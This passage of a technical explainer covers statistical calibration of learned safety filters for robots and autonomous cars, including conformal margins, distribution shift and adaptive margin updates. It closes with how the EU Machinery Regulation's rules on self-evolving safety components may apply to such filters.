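This bound applies to the safety policy when it starts from a random state in the set. But a filter usually hands control to that policy near the edge of the set, where a small error in the score can misclassify a state. If the 0.02% of states that lead to failure are concentrated there, the safety policy could fail in far more than 0.02% of interventions. To bound the failure rate of the filtered robot, the developer has to test the nominal policy and the filter together.

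### Calibrating the margin

Conformal prediction uses similar data to choose a safety margin. The developer measures how much the critic overestimates safety in held-out cases, then picks a margin that covers most of these errors. For example, with 99 cases and a target of 95%, the margin is the 95th smallest overestimate. If that is 3 centimetres, there is at least a 95% probability that the critic will overestimate safety in the next case by no more than 3 centimetres, so the developer can set ε to that value.

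Lin and Bansal prove that this method gives the same bound as counting failures. Both methods require the new case to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, which means that every order of the old and new cases is equally likely. The 95% applies to each estimate separately, so in an episode with 200 decisions, ten estimates could exceed the margin on average.

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, calibrated a filter this way before developing their filter for written constraints. In their simulation, a car has to overtake another while avoiding oncoming traffic. They trained five critics, each with its own safety policy, and calibrated each critic on 10,000 states. They found the true value of a state by running the safety policy from it and recording the outcome.

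Without a filter, the car had a violation in 46% of 50 trials. With a target of 94%, the calibrated filters reduced this to between 2% and 22%. The filter with the highest violation rate also had the largest margin.

Tabbara and colleagues suggest that the large margin made that filter switch too early. Its safety policy had trained mainly on states where danger was close, so it behaved unpredictably when it took over far from the other cars. This is plausible, but the large margin also means this filter's critic had overestimated safety the most to begin with, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. Combining all five filters reduced violations to 4%, close to the best single filter.

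Calibration changes when the filter intervenes, so the robot may no longer visit the states used for calibration. The researchers therefore add a second phase, in which they fix the margin, run complete new episodes with the filtered policy and apply the failure-counting bound. The combined filter had two violations in 50 trials, which would be compatible with a true violation rate of up to 12% at 95% confidence. This second test covers the system that will run, as long as its surroundings stay the same.

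### When the world differs from the calibration data

A statistical guarantee can fail when the environment changes, even if the robot stays the same. *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists changes in traffic density, visibility and social norms as possible causes. Suppose a filter fails in 0.5% of episodes in good light and 20% in dim light. If 1% of the calibration episodes are dim, the overall failure rate is 0.7%, and a test could correctly certify that the rate is below 1%. In a warehouse where 30% of episodes are dim, the same filter would fail in 6.4%. More calibration episodes with the original mix of lighting would not reveal this higher rate.

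The uncertainty-aware latent filter described earlier has the same limitation, because its limit u_max also comes from held-out recordings.

A safety filter can also change the behaviour it was calibrated on, which *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls an endogenous distribution shift. For example, a developer might record pedestrians around a car, calculate a safety margin from the recordings and add it to the car's filter. The car now brakes earlier, so pedestrians may step into the road sooner than they did in the recordings. Recalibrating on the new behaviour changes the margin, which can change the pedestrians' behaviour again.

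Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, deal with this by changing the policy gradually and enlarging the margin before each change. They assume a limit on how strongly people react:

largest change in people's positions ≤ β_T · largest change in the robot's commands

Suppose the calibrated margin around a pedestrian's predicted path is 1.2 metres, β_T is 2, and the next policy changes the car's acceleration by at most 0.1 metres per second squared. The pedestrian's position can then change by at most 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 metres, so a margin of 1.4 metres is enough for the new policy. Running the new policy then provides data for recalibration. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) uses a similar correction for barrier-function controllers.

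The method needs an initial policy that is already safe and a valid β_T. Nobody can measure β_T directly for a pedestrian, and a person who suddenly runs because a car has slowed down may react more strongly than any assumed limit. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested the method on a car with a pedestrian and on a quadcopter.

Calibration can also make a filter too cautious if the filter's errors are concentrated in a few situations. In *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, Hu (2026) simulates a car that must infer whether a person crossing the road is walking or riding a Segway, and where they are heading, while the person moves in ways that keep the car uncertain. If this inference fails in one region, standard calibration raises the filter's threshold everywhere. Hu instead verifies and uses the filter only where the inference should be reliable, which makes it substantially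 less restrictive.

### Adjusting the margin while the robot runs

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, let the margin change during operation. After each action, their filter, ACoFi, compares the Q-value it gave the action with a new estimate based on the next observation. It sets the margin to a quantile of the past overestimates, and adjusts which quantile it uses:

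αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ · (α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the latest overestimate exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, and a lower αₜ means a larger margin. In the car experiment, the target α was 0.2 and the step size λ was 0.05. Each error lowers αₜ by 0.04, and each step without an error raises it by 0.01. These changes cancel out when one step in five has an error.

The method guarantees that the average error rate approaches the target α even if conditions change. With these settings and a starting value of 0.2, the average after T steps is within 17/T of the 20% target, so it could be as high as 37% after 100 steps and 21.7% after 1,000.

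A guarantee that holds only on average is weak protection for a robot, because the errors can all fall in the few seconds before a crash. ACoFi also measures errors using the critic's own later scores. If the critic never recognises a glass door, its scores before and after an action can agree perfectly while the robot drives into the door. Huriot and colleagues themselves call the guarantee soft.

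In a simulated driving task with obstacles, ACoFi with α = 0.2 had 36 unsafe steps per 1,000, compared with 140 for a fixed threshold. The car reached about 1.2 goals per run with either filter and 5.9 without one. However, a step counted as unsafe if the critic's own value was too low, so these results don't show how many collisions ACoFi prevented.

### What the EU Machinery Regulation requires

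The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) sets safety requirements for machinery and applies from 20 January 2027. Its definition of machinery fits a typical robot arm, but the regulation excludes machines built for temporary research use in laboratories and most cars.

The regulation defines a safety component as a physical or digital component, including software, that performs a safety function and is sold separately. The definition covers only components whose failure would endanger people and that the machine can work without. A runtime safety filter sold as a separate product could meet this definition.

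Part A of Annex I, the stricter category, includes safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving" behaviour. It also includes machinery with built-in systems of this kind, though only those systems need the stricter assessment. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, states that third-party assessment is compulsory for everything in Part A, so the manufacturer cannot approve such a filter alone.

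It is less clear whether this covers a frozen network, whose weights no longer change after training. The regulation's list of definitions doesn't include "self-evolving". Two passages suggest that the term means behaviour that changes during use:

- Annex II lists "software ensuring safety functions" separately from self-evolving components, so not all safety software is self-evolving.
- Annex III requires manufacturers to assess hazards that could arise after sale from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour.

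On this reading, a frozen critic would fall outside the two machine-learning entries in Part A. But the wording could also cover behaviour that evolved during training. A frozen filter that qualifies as a safety component must still meet the regulation's general safety requirements.

A filter that adjusts its own margin, like ACoFi, is more likely to count as self-evolving. It may also conflict with a requirement in Annex III that forbids changes to settings or rules if they could lead to hazardous situations, including changes the machine makes while learning. ACoFi can reduce its margin to zero after a long run of accurate estimates, so a manufacturer would have to show that this is safe.

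Control systems with self-evolving behaviour that operate with some autonomy must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. Software-based safety systems in these machines must be able to record data on their safety decisions, and the manufacturer must keep the data for one year. For a runtime filter, these data could include each score, the threshold and the action that reached the motors.

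Annex III also requires that errors in a control system's logic do not lead to hazardous situations. The section with this rule gives no acceptable failure rate, so it doesn't settle whether a statistical bound of 1%, or even 0.01%, would be enough. If an objective can't be met with the current state of the art, the manufacturer must come as close to it as possible.
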